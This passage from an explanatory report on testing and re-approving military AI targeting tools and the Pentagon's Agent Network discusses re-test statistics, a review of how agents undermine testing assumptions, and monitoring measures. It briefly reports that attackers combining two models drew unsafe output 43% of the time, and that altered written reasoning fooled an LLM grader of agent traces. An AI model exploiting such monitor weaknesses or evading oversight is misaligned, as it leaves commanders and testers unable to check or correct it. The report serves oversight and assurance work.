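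Changes in the enemy's methods are harder to detect. If drones normally confirm 60 of every 100 reports, the figure would fall below 50 by chance less than one time in 50, so a month with 45 confirmations per 100 reports calls for a re-test. A drop in the number of marks is more ambiguous, because the launchers may have left or the enemy may have found a net that hides them. Analysts who read other intelligence may hear about the net before any of the tool's figures change.

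New uses tend to come from the people who know the work best. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technologists built dozens of prototype apps beside US Transportation Command operators during the Iran war. Williams reports in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* that Pentagon staff have also made more than 100,000 AI agents on unclassified networks with tools that need little programming. People who invent such uses rarely see them as changes to a tested system. In the launcher example, the signal would be the first time someone exports the tool's coordinates to the targeting database.

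### A re-test on 1,000 stored cases

Suppose the vendor delivers a new version of its detector. The testers run the old and new versions on 1,000 image tiles kept from earlier tests, each with an agreed answer. The old version answers 900 correctly. The new version gets 40 of those 900 wrong but corrects 25 of the old version's mistakes, so it answers 885 correctly.

The two versions do equally well on the other 935 tiles, so only the 65 changed answers help to compare them. If the versions were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to get better as worse. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

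(40 − 25)² ÷ (40 + 25) = 225 ÷ 65 = 3.46.

When two versions are equally good, the value exceeds 3.84 by chance only 5% of the time, so testers commonly use 3.84 as the limit. The result is below this limit, so the new detector passes.

That is weak evidence that the update is harmless, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from no loss of accuracy to a loss of about 3.1 percentage points. If the testers had kept 2,000 tiles and found the same pattern, with 80 answers worse and 50 better, the statistic would be 6.92 and the update would fail. A ministry with few stored cases will therefore pass updates that a better-equipped one would reject. A safer rule would be to set the largest acceptable loss beforehand, say two points, and accept an update only if the whole interval lies below that limit, which would rule out this update.

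Suppose 12 of the 40 new errors concern hospitals, perhaps because the new detector mistakes ambulances for launchers. The stored cases include 30 hospitals, and none of the 25 corrections involves a hospital.

| Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 40 | 25 | 3.46 |
| 30 hospitals | 12 | 0 | 12.0 |
| 970 others | 28 | 25 | 0.17 |

The update makes almost no difference except on hospitals. If the old version was right about 28 of the 30 hospitals, the new one is right about 16. Twelve changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 updates. The drop didn't show up in the overall test because hospitals make up only 3% of the cases. Even losing all 28 correct hospital answers would have lowered overall accuracy by only 2.8 points.

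Before the re-test, the testers should list the places that matter most, such as hospitals and schools, and set a separate limit for each. They should also check all 40 new errors by eye, which would take an afternoon.

The same test can miss a slow decline. Six updates could each score 1.5 points lower than the version before and pass, yet together lose nine points. Comparing every update with the version the official approved prevents this. The stored cases need additions too, because last winter's images won't show this winter's nets.

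### The Agent Network and the 2026 review

An AI agent may change between updates, so re-testing it after each update may not be enough. The agents in the Pentagon's Agent Network, announced on 25 June 2026, are meant to turn intelligence into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and Lumbra are supplying technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be military decision-making and predictive targeting. The department promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and says that the agents won't select or strike targets autonomously.

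Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods could support such a promise. They collected 240 test practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the methods rest on eight assumptions about the system being tested, and they argue that agents weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
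|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each | An agent devises its own actions, and two that look alike can have very different effects |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | It chooses its sources as it works |
| The set of connected systems stays as tested | It may gain new databases, tools and helper agents after fielding |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on the one before, so early differences grow |
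| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory alters its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| The goal stays the same | It reorders priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole behaves | Agents pass each other free text, and answers that are sound separately can clash |
| A person can supervise it | The operator has less time to step in and a poorer idea of what it will do next |

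The review illustrates the first row with two proposals to move a military unit. One transfers a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups actions by type would treat both as "unit reassignment" and might test only the harmless one.

### An agent that picks its own sources

Suppose the ministry replaces the launcher tool with an agent that can search satellite images, radar, intercepts and local social media. The testers want to know how cloud affects its accuracy. The agent answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on clear days, when it uses satellite images, and 70 of 100 on cloudy days. For the cloudy questions, it uses radar for 40 and gets 34 right, and uses social media for the other 60 and gets 36 right.

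The testers can't say whether the cloud or the social media posts caused the drop, because the agent changed its sources when the weather changed. It may also have used social media for the hardest questions. The testers could separate these effects by rerunning the cloudy cases with radar alone, but they would then be testing an agent that can't choose its sources. The real agent also judges what information it is missing, so the testers may never learn about a gap it overlooked.

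The agent's test results can go out of date even when its software hasn't changed, and the usual rules don't call for a re-test in that case. In its second week, for example, the agent might conclude that the vehicles at a depot are decoys, save a note saying so, and a month later skip the depot because of it. Richard and colleagues point out that an officer who takes over a shift may inherit such a conclusion without knowing whether it began as an observation or as the system's own inference.

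Saved notes also undermine the statistical calculations behind testing, which require independent trials. If 59 runs all rely on the note about decoys, they may provide little more evidence than a single trial.

A ministry can make some of these assumptions hold again by making the agent less flexible, for example by limiting it to four named sources and erasing its memory every morning. Richard and colleagues object that freezing the memory of an agent that maintains a picture of the battlefield would remove the ability that makes it useful. For an agent that only directs drones, the loss seems tolerable.

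They ran no trials, so their argument relies mainly on reasoning about how agents work. They also saw only public documents, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The launcher detector falls outside their review, which excludes conventional machine learning and language models that keep no memory between requests.

### The claims that testers can still support

Richard and colleagues find that public test methods can't support a broad claim about how a whole agent system behaves. They propose ten narrower claims, which an assurance case could support if the methods mature.

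Three of the claims limit what the agent may do. Testers vouch for it only in a stated role and setting, they can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks right, and software checks its most consequential actions against written rules before those actions take effect. One such rule might block the launcher agent from sending any message to the targeting database.

Another three deal with change over time. Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. A correction reaches every place where the agent stored the mistake, soon enough to matter. For example, deleting the note about decoys isn't enough if the agent has already copied its conclusion into a weekly summary.

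The remaining four apply to teams of agents. Testers test the team as a whole instead of inferring its behaviour from its members, examine the messages between agents, trace failures to their origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43% of the time, though each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The attackers chose the combination, so the figure doesn't predict how often an ordinary team would fail.

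Many of the supporting methods are new and untried in military command. For example, testers can have a language model grade an agent's recorded steps. But in one study, changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the grader's false positives by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use such graders to find cases worth examining, not to certify a system.

They do not assess one of the eight assumptions, that a person can supervise the agent. Testing it would take experiments with people, which the 240 practices don't include, and a measured baseline of the agent's behaviour against which to judge an operator's reliance. They call this the largest gap. The Pentagon's assurances about Agent Network depend most on this assumption, because the department says commanders will remain in charge of every decision. A high approval rate can mean that officers have stopped checking,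 so the review recommends recording how often operators reject an agent's proposals, and why.

### Keeping approvals up to date on classified networks

Richard and colleagues conclude that whoever fields an agent has to keep reassessing that decision for as long as the agent is in use. The measures they and others propose would also suit the launcher tool, but each is harder to carry out on a classified network, where fewer people and machines are allowed to do the work.

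**Monitoring in use.** Besides nightly questions, the ministry could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, replay a sample of live work through it and compare its answers with the live system's. This would take extra computing power on the classified network and cleared staff to read the results. The logs are also sensitive. Garrett Lee of the software firm Broadcom warned in November that AI can combine maintenance, supply and deployment records into an assessment of a unit's weaknesses that no single document contains, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. An agent's log may therefore need tighter protection than any of its sources, so fewer people could review it.

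The number of agents is also a problem. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that a defence intelligence security official with no direct role in Agent Network called tracking every agent's performance a major challenge. Vendors could take on some of the work, but the terms of their access are unsettled. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks* reports that in October the Pentagon ordered a study of how commercial providers should get authorisation, network access and customer data in classified settings.

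A headquarters can stage a release by giving a new version to one shift or sector first. US Army Cyber Command does something similar with the AI agents it has been developing since April. People check the agents' work daily, and the command plans to give the agents more autonomy as they prove reliable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). The account comes from the commanding general and includes no error rates.

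A stage also has to last long enough for faults to appear. If a fault spoils one report in 100 and the trial shift sends ten reports a day, there is about a 50% chance of a bad report within a week and a 95% chance within a month. Until the stage ends, the ministry has to run and secure two versions on the classified network, and most analysts go without the improvement.

**Expiry dates.** The official could approve the launcher tool until 1 December, when the snow usually comes, or until any model in it changes, whichever is sooner. Renewal would need new evidence. A full operator trial each time would take cleared analysts off their work, so the ministry might agree in advance on small changes that need only the automated tests. Richard and colleagues borrow this idea from medical device regulation. An approval can also run out in the middle of a crisis, when the official will be tempted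 to extend it without reading the new evidence. A fallback would reduce that pressure, for example by letting the tool stay in use after 1 December only if a second analyst opened every image.

Some gaps in the test evidence will remain, such as how the tool performs in snow. The approval can name the officer who accepts the risk from each gap and the date by which that officer must close the gap or accept the risk again. On a classified network, this officer needs clearance for all the evidence, including sources that the vendor and some of the testers may not see. Military staff change posts every few years, so the next officer has to review the risk and accept it in writing.

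Analysts could report faults with a button beside each output that saves the image, the draft, the software version and their comment. An engineer without clearance can't open the report, so somebody has to write a version that the engineer may read. Even a sentence such as "the detector misses launchers under nets with a square pattern" would be valuable to the enemy. A cleared engineer at the headquarters could read the original, but the vendor will charge for one and may have few to send. Reports also cover only the faults that analysts notice, so the testers should keep running the nightly questions even after a month without complaints.
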